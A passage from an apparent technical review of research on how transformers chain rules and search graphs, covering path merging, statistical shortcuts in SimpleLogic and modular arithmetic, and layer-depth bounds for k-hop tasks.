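A smaller analysis in the appendix supports the doubling more directly. Saparov and colleagues took 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and recorded how far apart the two vertices in each merge were along the path. In the network trained on all balanced graphs, a vertex copied mostly from the vertex one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3, and four steps before it in layer 4. These distances match the table above, with the sets extending backwards from the goal towards the start, and stepwise chaining would not produce them. In the network trained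 on lookaheads up to 12, the pattern is less clear, with layers 1 and 4 apparently working backwards and layers 2 and 3 forwards. The researchers suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights.

A merge is "maximal" if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. For example, if vertex 1 copies from vertex 2 while vertex 2 holds {2, 3}, the merge is maximal if no larger set is available. In the network trained on all balanced graphs, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, and the rest were smaller than they could have been. Saparov and colleagues argue that training does not push the network to do better, because the training lookaheads are not matched to powers of two and the network has more layers than it needs. If reach simply doubles with each layer, five layers cover 16 edges and six cover 32, so a lookahead of 20 uses the sixth layer but only part of the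 reach it could add.

### Explained inputs with wrong answers

The paper gives accuracy and the share of explained inputs in separate figures. Some of them, side by side:

| Network trained on | Lookahead tested | Correct answers | Inputs "explained" by path merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, up to 20 | 10 | 96% | 99% |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 19 | 98% | 92% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% |
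| Balanced, up to 12 | 17 | 53% | 87% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% |
| Naive | 5 | 26% | 88% |
| Naive | 10 | 33% | 52% |

At a lookahead of 17, a graph of 41 vertices has room for only two full-length branches, so the network's 53% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve. Yet path merging "explains" 87% of the inputs. If both samples are representative, the network answered at least a third of the inputs (87% minus 53%) wrongly even though they passed the test for path merging. For the network trained on naive graphs, at a lookahead of 5, the same calculation gives at least 62%.

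An unbroken series of merges shows that information about each vertex on the path reaches the final token, but not that the network used this information to choose its answer. The network might collect the sets along both branches and then pick the wrong branch, or it might choose by some heuristic while the merges happen without affecting its answer. A high share of explained inputs is therefore evidence that merging takes place, but much weaker evidence that merging produces the answers.

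The definition of a merge is also loose. If the final token picks up one more vertex per layer, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, each step joins a growing set to a very small one, so it would probably count as a merge too. The share of explained inputs therefore can't distinguish path merging from stepwise chaining for lookaheads up to about five. It can for longer lookaheads, which are too far to reach at one step per layer. The high accuracy at long lookaheads and the doubling distances are therefore more informative than the headline percentages.

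The test also doesn't show that vertices off the path to the goal collect sets. Saparov and colleagues hypothesise that *every* vertex builds a set at the same time, but the method keeps only operations that affect the output, and both the criterion and the distance analysis cover only vertices on the path. The results are what one would expect if the other vertices were also collecting sets.

The discarded operations are harder to judge, because Saparov and colleagues do not report how many there were or how the results change with other settings of the three thresholds. They acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some examples. They also did not replace all the merges at once, as causal scrubbing would, to see whether the network stayed accurate. The untrained control doesn't make up for this, because it shows that an untrained network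 fails the test but not whether a trained network using a different method would also fail.

Trained networks sometimes use quite different methods. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten vertices. One of these networks reached 99.4% accuracy on new graphs. After its first layer, the states for two edges were closer together when the edges were closer in the graph. The distances between states correlated with those from spectral decomposition, a standard mathematical technique that assigns coordinates to a graph's parts according to how they are connected. In the second layer, some heads attended to the edges around the current vertex and others to the edges around the target. The researchers inferred that the network picks the next edge by its distance to the target. They found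 no evidence of the usual algorithms, which build up distances step by step. When they programmed the distance rule directly, without a neural network, it found the shortest path 99.3% of the time.

This procedure is like judging which road heads towards a town without tracing the route. It doesn't need sets of reachable vertices, and two layers are enough for paths of up to nine edges. It is also approximate, and the networks made most of their errors on graphs with many paths almost as short as the best one. Cohen and colleagues' graphs are tiny and undirected, and nearness is probably a worse guide in directed graphs, so their result is not direct evidence against path merging in Saparov and colleagues' networks. But it shows that a network can find paths with near-perfect accuracy in very few layers using an algorithm that a search for merges isn't designed to detect.

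### How far the learned search extends

If a network had learned to merge the largest sets available in every layer, it should handle lookaheads somewhat beyond those in its training data without further training. Saparov and colleagues trained a network on lookaheads up to 12. Its accuracy was 99% at 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16, and about 50% from 17 on. They attribute this decline to the non-maximal merges. On that account, the network learned path merging only as far as its training problems required, and did not build the larger sets that longer problems need.

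Graph size was a more serious obstacle. In a separate experiment, they trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs with maximum sizes from 8 to about 50 vertices. For each maximum size, they trained 14 networks from different random starting weights, each on 236 million examples. They counted a network as having learned the task if it reached 99.5% accuracy on its training data. The share of networks that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew.

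Larger networks did not solve the problem. Saparov and colleagues fixed the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and trained networks with between 0.9 million and 60.4 million parameters, four of each size. The larger networks got through early training faster but stalled at the same plateau, and the number of examples they needed to get past it had no clear relation to their size. Networks with a causal mask and a more common position encoding had the same trouble with larger graphs, so the difficulty does not come from the unusual design that the researchers chose to make their networks easier to analyse.

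Writing out the steps helped only in part. Three-layer networks trained to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up, learned the task at every graph size tested, up to 47 vertices. But larger graphs still took more training. Wider networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall, because each example took more work to process.

From these results Saparov and colleagues infer that future transformers will not learn to search by standard training alone. This goes far beyond their evidence, which comes from networks of 60 million parameters trained on meaningless graphs. They allow that much larger networks might acquire the ability, or that training on easy examples before hard ones or using an architecture that reuses its layers might help. Their data support the narrower claim that, over the range they tested, the limit was in what training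 found, since the network trained on all balanced graphs shows that six layers are enough for 41 vertices.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies star graphs, on which networks with a causal mask had done no better than chance when every training graph had the same shape and size. Several small changes made the task learnable, including training on arms of different lengths. Like Xu and colleagues, Frydenlund attributes Saparov and colleagues' success to their varied training problems. But all of these changes stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, which agrees with Saparov and colleagues' findings on scale.

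Frydenlund disagrees about what is difficult. In one experiment, the network first had to write out the two ends of each arm as a pair. It could find the right starting vertex but usually failed to connect it with the vertex at the other end, even though following an arm involves no choices. If that is the main difficulty, larger graphs are hard because the network has to piece chains together from shuffled edges, and searching among alternatives adds little difficulty. Frydenlund therefore warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general, and suggests that the trouble may be specific to these artificial settings. The study leaves open whether the doubling procedure is harder to learn than one step per layer. It measured accuracy and did not repeat the computation-graph analysis, so the internal evidence for merging at every vertex still comes mainly from Saparov and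 colleagues' networks.

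## Statistical shortcuts that look like rule chaining

The strongest case that apparent deduction is pattern matching rests on networks that seem to have mastered a task, but whose accuracy falls to about the level of guessing when researchers sample the same kind of problem in a different way. For example, Saparov and colleagues' network trained on naive graphs scored 99% on new graphs of the same type, but only 26% on balanced graphs with a lookahead of 5.

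### Early confidence

Clark and colleagues had good reasons to think that transformers could learn to apply rules. The network they trained on proofs of up to three steps answered 97.6% of five-step questions correctly. They also deleted sentences one at a time from puzzles whose question followed from the facts. The network switched its answer to "false" 81% of the time when the proof needed the deleted sentence, but kept its answer more than 99% of the time when it did not. Counting sentences could not explain this difference, because either deletion shortens the puzzle by one sentence.

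Clark and colleagues also found that a network trained on proofs of up to two steps scored 98.8% on two-step questions, but 71.1% on three-step questions and 37.2% on five-step questions. On the most complex of their hand-written puzzles about electrical circuits, the network trained on the deepest questions scored 76.7%, while one trained on questions of at most one step scored 97.5%. They traced almost all of these errors to a form of question that was very rare in the training data. Their main test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so high accuracy on them could not show whether the network relied on regularities in the generator's output.

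### SimpleLogic: one set of puzzles, two ways to sample it

Zhang and colleagues designed the SimpleLogic puzzles to test whether transformers chain rules or use statistical shortcuts. Each puzzle contains 5 to 30 statements such as "Alice is happy", with adjectives from a list of 150. It has at least one fact and up to four times as many rules as statements. Each rule has one to three premises, and no question needs more than six steps. The wording follows a fixed template, and the adjectives' meanings don't affect the answers.

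Over 99.99% of the puzzles in this set have 30 statements and 120 rules, so drawing from it uniformly would be useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers. *Rule-priority* sampling first draws the number of statements, facts and rules, then picks the facts, the rules and a question at random, and works out the answer by applying the rules. *Label-priority* sampling first arranges the statements in levels and marks each one true or false at random, then draws facts and rules consistent with these marks. Both samplers can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities. A puzzle has the same correct answer whichever sampler drew it, so a network that had learned deduction from one sampler's puzzles should also succeed on the other's.

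They drew 560,000 puzzles with each sampler, 80,000 for each depth from 0 to 6, and trained a copy of BERT on each collection, holding some puzzles back for testing. They then trained a third copy on a mixture of the two and tested it on a variant of label-priority sampling that tends to create more alternative proofs. The table gives the accuracy in percent by proof depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
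|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Mixture | Variant of label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

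Each network was nearly perfect on puzzles from its own sampler and failed on many of the others. The mixture restored high accuracy on both samples but not on the variant. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the main experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and found the same pattern, although some figures differed. Their network trained on label-priority puzzles scored 92.5% on one-step rule-priority puzzles, compared with 66.9% in the original, but 64.5% at two steps. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) reports that a network trained on SimpleLogic did no better on other logic datasets either. That is weaker evidence, because the datasets differ in language and logic, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed only the sampling.

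A lack of capacity does not explain the failure, as the hand-set weights of Zhang and colleagues show. In their construction, the first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for premises and one for the conclusion. Rules with fewer premises get dummy premises that always count as true. Each slot holds a code that identifies the statement and a number for its truth value. In every later layer, three attention heads, one per premise, look for conclusions with the same code and copy their truth values. Attention weights are never perfectly sharp, so the copied value is at least 0.8 for a premise that has been established and at most 0.2 for one that has not. The feed-forward part adds the three values to get a sum *s* and computes

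10 · [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three premises hold, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If one is missing, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. This construction allows ten steps, which is more than SimpleLogic needs.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, cite a demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, that further training on examples of a logic task can destroy weights that already solve the task exactly. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which keeps changing the weights even after the network gets every training answer right.

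### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to *statistical features*, which are properties of a puzzle that correlate strongly with its answer. Their main example is the number of rules. The earlier worked example has the fact A and nine statements, A to I. Removing C→D leaves six rules, and five statements follow. With all seven rules, seven statements follow, and adding an eighth rule, A→H, would make all nine follow. The chance that a randomly chosen statement follows therefore rises from 5/9 to 7/9 to 1 as rules are added.

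The same holds for any puzzle, since adding rules never invalidates a proof. In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80.

The link between the number of rules and the answer comes from the logic, so any sampler that draws rules without regard to the answer will reproduce it. In most language datasets, shortcuts come from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the examples, and more careful work can remove them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the link between rule count and answer also appears in label-priority and uniform samples. However, its strength varies between samplers, so a network that has learned the link from one sample will misjudge puzzles from another. This would explain why accuracy is high on the training distribution and low elsewhere.

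The number of facts also correlates with the answer, for the same reason. So does the average rule length, because a rule with three premises is less likely to apply than a rule with one. In path-finding, the number of edges at a vertex is similarly informative. Such features are more informative in combination. In the rule-priority sample, 90.8% of puzzles with 15 facts have the answer "true". The share rises to 97.5% among those with an average rule length between 2.65 and 2.75, counting each fact as a rule of length one, and to 99.1% among those that also have exactly 58 rules.

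### Removing one cue, and the cost of removing several

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority sample. For every rule count up to 80, half of the puzzles were provable, and each rule count remained as common as before. They then compared networks trained on the original and the balanced sample. On six-step puzzles:

| Trained on | Original rule-priority | Balanced rule-priority | Label-priority |
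|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first network may do worse on the balanced puzzles for reasons other than reliance on the rule count, which Zhang and colleagues argue is the only explanation. Balancing discards many provable puzzles with a large number of rules. These probably have several proofs each, so the remaining puzzles may be harder even for a genuine deduction procedure. The improvement on label-priority puzzles is better evidence that the network relied on the rule count, since the training data changed and the test did not. But it closes only about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% that BERT reached when it trained on label-priority puzzles. If statistical features account for the rest of the gap, the network must have used several of them.

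Removing several features at once soon requires drawing far more puzzles than are kept. If a share *p* of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "true", and *p* is more than a half, researchers can balance the group only by keeping a fraction 2(1 − p) of it, so they have to draw about 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles as they need. For the three combinations above, that is 5.5, 20 and 55.6 times as many. These are lower bounds, because each covers a single combination of values and others may be more lopsided. For the rule count alone, balancing up to 80 rules required 5.6 million puzzles, ten times the size of the final sample, and going up to 110 rules would have required over a hundred times its size.

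Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can remove all statistical features from training data. Their calculation applies to filtering randomly drawn puzzles, but researchers can also construct balanced puzzles directly. Vompa and Tammet generated pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers, which cut the correlation between rule count and answer from 0.277 to 0.019, although more complex features remained. Saparov and colleagues also designed their balanced graphs to keep such cues out of the data.

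György and colleagues argue more generally that a finite training sample can miss the inputs that distinguish the correct rule from a similar one, even if every possible input has some chance of appearing. Suppose a network is given two *m*-digit binary numbers and must learn whether the correct rule tests if the first is *at least as large as* the second or *strictly larger*. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens once in 2^m random inputs. For at least one of the rules, any learning method trained on fewer than 2^(m−1) examples has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing wrongly when that rule is correct. For 50-digit numbers, 2^(m−1) is about 560 trillion. Similarly, in SimpleLogic, rule-priority sampling can produce every label-priority puzzle, but it may produce the informative ones so rarely that they have almost no effect on training.

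Changing what the network has to output can help more than adding examples. Enström and colleagues trained BART, a text-generating transformer, to name only the next applicable rule. A conventional program applied the rule, added the conclusion to the puzzle and passed it back. This system scored above 99.8% on every sample, whichever one it had trained on. A second version, trained to write the whole proof at once, did little better than BERT overall and still learned shortcuts. For each output, the first system's network only has to match one rule against the known facts, while the program keeps track of what has been proved. The result shows that a transformer can learn a single inference without relying on the statistics of the sample, but it is not evidence that a network can chain six inferences within one forward pass.

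### A shortcut in arithmetic

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), Lin, Xie and colleagues identified a shortcut that makes more precise predictions. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from scratch to answer problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?" without writing out steps. Each step after the first uses the previous result, as in a chain of rules. The training problems had one to five steps. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so there are 23 possible answers.

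When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network learned to chain them. It solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Activation patching showed that the effect of an early number moved from the end of one step to the end of the next through successive layers. When Lin and colleagues restricted attention to the six tokens of the current step, the network lost this ability completely. It quickly recovered when they let it see the result of the previous step.

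They then trained the network on problems with the steps in varying order, and its accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. Most of the errors came from problems that subtract a variable, as in b = 3 − a, instead of subtracting a number, as in b = a − 3. With the steps in random order, accuracy depended on how many variables the problem subtracts:

| Steps | 0 subtracted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
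|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
| 5 | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

Lin and colleagues infer that the network ignores the variables and adds up the numbers with their signs. In the example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct answer, 9. But if the second step is b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 should change sign. The shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but the correct answer is −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, which is 22 modulo 23.

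Several other results fit this explanation. On five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables, the network did no better than guessing, which would be right about 4% of the time. Each step after the first subtracts a variable with probability one quarter, so about 32% of five-step problems (0.75^4) contain no subtracted variables. A network that solved only these would score 32%, close to the 37% that the real network reached with the steps in random order. The order of the steps made little difference to accuracy, as expected if the network is adding numbers. The network trained on ordered steps did almost as well on seven-step problems with many subtracted variables as on those with none, so subtracting a variable is not hard in itself.

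Lin and colleagues also tested a larger, pretrained GPT-2 network by patching its states on three-step problems. Only the states at the numbers and at the output mattered, unless the problem subtracted a variable, in which case the state at that variable mattered too. This supports the shortcut explanation, but also suggests that the same network works out an intermediate value when adding the numbers would give the wrong answer.

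More data greatly improved accuracy in their experiments, although they argue that it does not cure the problem. On five-step problems in random order that subtract a variable at every opportunity, the larger network scored 8%. Doubling the number of problem templates to 50,000 for each length raised this to 26%, and using 500,000 five-step templates raised it to 44%. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the network was beginning to track variables or learning more special cases.

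GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, showed the same weakness when Lin and colleagues told it to answer three-step problems directly. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

### What a failure on new puzzles can establish

If a network is nearly perfect on SimpleLogic problems sampled one way but close to guessing on problems sampled another way, it has not learned the general rule, because the sampling method doesn't change the correct answers. But accuracy alone is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' further claim that BERT learned statistical features instead.

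A network that really chains rules but stops too early also fails on deeper puzzles. Suppose it correctly performs three rounds of derivation and answers "false" if it has not reached the statement by then. It solves every puzzle that needs three rounds or fewer. On deeper puzzles, it is right about every unprovable statement and wrong about every provable one, so if half are provable, it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Clark and colleagues' network trained on two-step proofs scored below 50% on four- and five-step questions, most of which were provable, as expected if it stopped early. The hand-set BERT certainly chains rules, but it would show a similar drop on puzzles that need more than ten steps.

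The network trained on rule-priority puzzles also looks like this when tested on label-priority puzzles. Its accuracy is nearly perfect up to two steps, then declines steadily to 57.3% at six. BERT has enough layers for six steps, but Xu and colleagues found that trained networks don't always use all their available layers. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network scored 95.5% on six-step rule-priority puzzles. It must have answered those some other way, plausibly by using cues such as the number of rules.

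The reverse test is harder to explain by a procedure that stops after too few rounds. BERT trained on label-priority puzzles fell to 53.0% accuracy on rule-priority puzzles at two steps, then rose to 69.2% at six. A procedure that runs out of rounds should not improve on longer proofs, so this recovery is better evidence of a shortcut than the size of the drop. Enström and colleagues found that "false" answers became more common with depth in their data, and that their whole-proof network trained on label-priority puzzles answered "false" too often. If BERT had the same bias, its accuracy would rise with depth without any deduction.

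Knowing whether the errors are false positives or false negatives would help settle the question. A procedure that stops early never labels an unprovable statement true, but a network that relies on the number of rules will do so whenever there are many rules. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy at each depth without separating the two kinds of error, and they did not examine the network's internal states.

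Papers use the word "shortcut" in different senses, which blurs the distinction further. György and colleagues call any learned function a shortcut if its worst-case error is no better than guessing, so a single wrong answer is enough. Under that definition, even the hand-set BERT would count as a shortcut if the possible puzzles included one that needed eleven steps. Lin and colleagues use the word for adding up signed numbers, which always gives the correct result when no variable is subtracted. The number of rules, by contrast, makes an answer more likely but doesn't prove it.

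## How many layers a longer proof needs

The number of extra layers a network needs as proofs get longer is better evidence of how it deduces than its accuracy at one proof length. When a proof doubles in length, stepwise chaining needs about twice as many layers, path merging needs one more, and a shortcut needs no extra layers.

### Sixteen hops in six layers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied this relation with a task they call *k-hop induction heads*. The input is a string of letters. To take one hop from a letter, you find its most recent earlier occurrence and move to the letter that came right after it. In the string b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last letter is a. The previous a comes just before a b, so one hop gives b. The last b before that one comes just before a c, so two hops give c. In symbols, where X_i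 is the letter at position *i*:

find(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which X_(j−1) = X_i

The answer for *k* hops is the letter at the position reached by applying "find" *k* times. Each pair of neighbouring letters works like a one-premise rule, "a leads to b". The string always determines the next rule, so the task tests how far a network can follow a chain, but not how it chooses between branches.

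They constructed a transformer for this task with one attention head per layer, a causal mask and a width that doesn't grow with the input. In the first layer, each token copies the letter before it. In the second, each token finds the latest position whose preceding letter matches its own and stores that position as a pointer one hop back. In the third, each token looks up the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there, so its own pointer now reaches two hops back. Each later layer repeats this step, doubling the reach to four hops, then eight, then sixteen. This is the simplest form of path merging, because each token has only one path to extend.

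Sixteen hops therefore take six layers. A network that takes one hop per layer would need 17, since it completes the first hop only in its second layer. For 32 hops, the two networks need 7 and 33 layers.

Sanford and colleagues give the number of layers for *k* hops as ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula is right when *k* is a power of two, but it seems to be one layer too low for other values. For three hops it gives three layers, but a pointer built this way spans only two hops after three layers. Rounding up gives four layers, which also better matches the networks they trained.

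Those networks had two to six layers. The researchers trained each of them on questions of up to 16 hops, using strings of 100 tokens with only four different letters. The table compares the longest chain they handled with small error to the two predictions:

| Layers | One hop per layer | Doubling | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
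| 6 | 5 | 16 | 16 (the longest tested) |

The two procedures give the same prediction up to three layers and differ by only one hop at four layers, so only the last two rows clearly separate them. In those rows, the trained networks match the doubling procedure.

The attention patterns support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Sanford and colleagues picked out one head in each of the last four layers of the six-layer network. These heads attended to positions one, two, three and eight hops back, whereas the construction uses one, two, four and eight. Those four heads could not cover 16 hops by themselves, so others must contribute. One head in the last layer changed its jump with the number of hops in the question, which would be consistent with the network using this layer to cover the remaining distance. The researchers did not intervene on any of these heads.

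When Sanford and colleagues doubled a network's width and number of heads, it did about as well as a narrower network with one extra layer. Networks with too few layers also did better than guessing. On 16-hop questions, a four-layer network got about 39% of the letters right, compared with about 25% for guessing among four letters. They suspect that wide networks can exploit the short strings and small alphabet without following the pointers.

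### Whether a network could manage with fewer layers

The doubling construction shows that a logarithmic number of layers is enough. To argue that it is also necessary, Sanford and colleagues compare transformers with *massively parallel computation*, a model of distributed computing in which many machines each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. They prove that such machines can imitate a transformer of limited width in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. A task that needs many rounds therefore needs many layers too.

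Their argument depends on the *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture*, which computer scientists widely accept but nobody has proved. According to the conjecture, if each machine's memory is much smaller than the input, the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log *n* to tell a single ring of *n* vertices from two separate rings of *n*/2 vertices.

Sanford and colleagues turn the ring problem into a string of tokens. Each edge becomes a group of nine tokens that takes two hops to cross, and the string repeats the full list of edges *k*/2 times because hops only move backwards through the text. After *k* hops from vertex 1, the network has crossed *k*/2 edges, which brings it back to vertex 1 if the input was two rings of *k*/2 vertices, or halfway round if it was one ring of *k* vertices. A network that could take *k* hops in far fewer than log *k* layers would therefore solve the ring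 problem faster than the conjecture allows.

This bound applies only to networks whose width times number of heads grows more slowly than *k*. In a wider network, a single token could collect so much of the prompt that the feed-forward part could work out the answer alone. The bound also leaves out a constant factor, so we can't use it to determine whether 16 hops need exactly six layers. It doesn't apply to the networks in the table, because even the narrower ones had a width of 128 and four heads, a product of 512, for chains of at most 16 hops. Their agreement with the doubling is therefore a finding about training that the bound doesn't imply. The bound also covers only networks that are right on every input, so a shortcut that is usually right may need very few layers.

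*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to a family of tasks equivalent to deciding whether a graph is connected. Logarithmic depth is enough for all of them and, under the same kind of conjecture, necessary. The lower bound holds even if the prompt contains extra blank tokens, up to a number polynomial in the input size. Extra tokens can therefore make up for some missing layers, as the register tokens do in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, but if the conjecture is true, they can't replace logarithmic depth.

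Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with *d* layers can decide whether one vertex leads to another in any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) vertices. Their construction uses two layers for each doubling of the number of vertices, plus a fixed 20. That comes to 31 layers for 41 vertices, yet Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer network to find paths in graphs of that size. The results are compatible because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is correct on every graph, including those with no path, while the trained network always had a path to find and made occasional mistakes.

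The logarithmic depth depends on processing all tokens in parallel. Sanford and colleagues show that a recurrent network, which reads its input in order, needs either *k* layers or a width that grows with input length. Similarly, a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps needs at least *k* written tokens unless it is very wide. Neither proof relies on the ring conjecture.

### Rules with several premises

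These results all concern chains or graphs, in which each rule has one premise. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect rules with several premises to be harder. Circuits of logarithmic depth can decide whether a path exists, and Merrill and Sabharwal place transformers of logarithmic depth in the same class as these circuits. But deciding whether a statement follows from a set of Horn rules is *P-complete*. This means that one can translate every problem a conventional program solves in polynomial time into a question about Horn rules, using little computation. If circuits of logarithmic depth could answer every such question, they could solve all those problems, and most complexity theorists doubt that they can.

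When rules have several premises, path merging may require a network to store many combinations of facts. Suppose G follows from ten statements together, and each of the ten follows from either of two facts of its own. Then 2^10 = 1,024 different sets of facts would each be enough to prove G, and path merging would have to store them all or compress them somehow. With single-premise rules, one statement is always enough to prove another, so the network would never have to store more statements for G than the puzzle contains.

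Exhaustive derivation avoids the problem because it uses only statements it has already established. In one round it marks which of the ten are true, and in the next it derives G. However, it needs a round for every level of the proof. The doubling trick regroups a chain so that work on the second half can start before the first half is finished, but this is generally hard when a rule needs several premises.

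P-completeness concerns the hardest problems as their size grows, so it doesn't make every puzzle with several premises difficult. A balanced proof that uses two-premise rules to combine 1,024 facts is only ten levels deep, and exhaustive derivation would complete it in ten rounds. P-completeness also doesn't explain why BERT failed on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, because BERT has enough layers to solve them.

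### Sixteen inputs in four layers

The difference between a proof's size and its depth matters in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's parity task, a network receives 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of 16 of them without being told which 16. The products form a balanced tree, in which eight pairs give eight products, then four, then two, then the answer. A four-layer network reached 100% accuracy, and in each layer the attention at every intermediate product concentrated on that product's two inputs.

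The network computes one level of the tree per layer, so it handles 16 inputs in four layers without the doubling used on plain chains. The tree is shallow because multiplication allows regrouping. Multiplying 16 numbers from left to right takes 15 consecutive steps, while multiplying them in pairs takes four rounds. In terms of rules, the network performs exhaustive derivation on a shallow proof, where each product has two premises.

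Huang and colleagues also built the tree into the training. They first gave the network the correct value of every intermediate product, then blanked these values out one level at a time over four stages. A mask let each product receive information only from lower levels, and fixed switches assigned each level to its own layer. The network had to learn which two positions feed each product, and these are the same for every input, whereas in deduction the proof changes with every prompt. The experiment shows that training can move written steps into the layers, but not how many layers a network would use without this imposed structure.

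Parity shows how large the gap can be between what a network can represent and what it can learn. Four layers are enough to represent the solution, but theory implies that training on final answers alone, with a feasible number of examples and approximate gradients, can't do appreciably better than guessing. To learn the solution, the network needs the intermediate values during training.

### A construction that training has not reached

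Ma and Sojoudi's hand-built network for graph search uses the same doubling, and with seven layers it would look 17 edges ahead. For each child of the current vertex, the last layer checks whether the goal can be reached through that child within that distance. The result is only yes or no, so when several children qualify, the network takes the first in a fixed order, which may not be on the shortest path. If none qualifies, it goes back to ordinary depth-first search.

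The network they trained has two layers and does none of this. They set the first layer and most of the second by hand, and trained only the weights that determine which tokens the second layer attends to. The training graphs all had the same shape, with the vertex labels shuffled. The network learned to move to an unvisited child if there was one and otherwise to back up, writing out each move. After enough training, it chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs of 16 vertices. This is good evidence for the two-layer search but no evidence that training finds the doubling layers.

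They also prove that depth and width can substitute for each other. They measure a network's size as heads times width times numerical precision. In a graph with many edges, a one-layer network needs a size that grows with the square of the number of vertices *N* just to output a vertex's only child. With two layers, a size of order *N* log *N* is enough for the whole search.

### Hops that become readable in order

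*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studies a *looped transformer*, which applies the same block of layers several times. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node ring in random order, then gives a start node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. Going backwards around the ring is sometimes shorter, so no question needs more than eight steps in a row. Training began with single hops and added longer walks, and the only training targets were the tokens of the prompt and its answers.

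A four-layer block applied eight times, for 32 layers of computation, solved the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer network with separate weights in each layer never solved it at the same learning rate, but did in four of five runs at a lower rate. In the main comparison, which used a single learning rate, no network with eight or fewer layers of computation succeeded. The construction by Sanford and colleagues handles eight hops of its own task in five layers, so the looped networks probably used far more layers than a doubling procedure would need.

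Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to read each node on the walk from the state just before the answer. In the looped networks, the nodes usually became readable in the order of the walk, but the pace depended on the number of iterations:

- A two-layer block with 16 iterations took about one hop per iteration in two of the three runs they probed, and finished by the twelfth.
- A four-layer block with eight iterations also took about one hop per iteration.
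- An eight-layer block with four iterations fitted several hops into one iteration.

At these rates, eight hops take 24 to 32 layers, which is slower than one hop per layer. The networks read the nodes in order, which fits stepwise chaining. But none of them needed to chain hops faster, so these results don't show whether a network could.

By contrast, once the ordinary 32-layer network had learned to answer four-hop questions, probes found no node beyond the start in its first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. Those first 25 layers may still have done useful work, because the probes read only one position. The network may have been joining edges at other tokens and passing the results to that position late.

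To test whether the looped network uses the readable nodes, Sesodia and colleagues ran it on a second prompt with the same ring but a different start node. They copied the internal states near the answer into the original run after a given iteration. In two of three runs, copying after the second iteration was enough to make the network always give the second prompt's answer. In the third run, this first happened when they copied after the sixth iteration.

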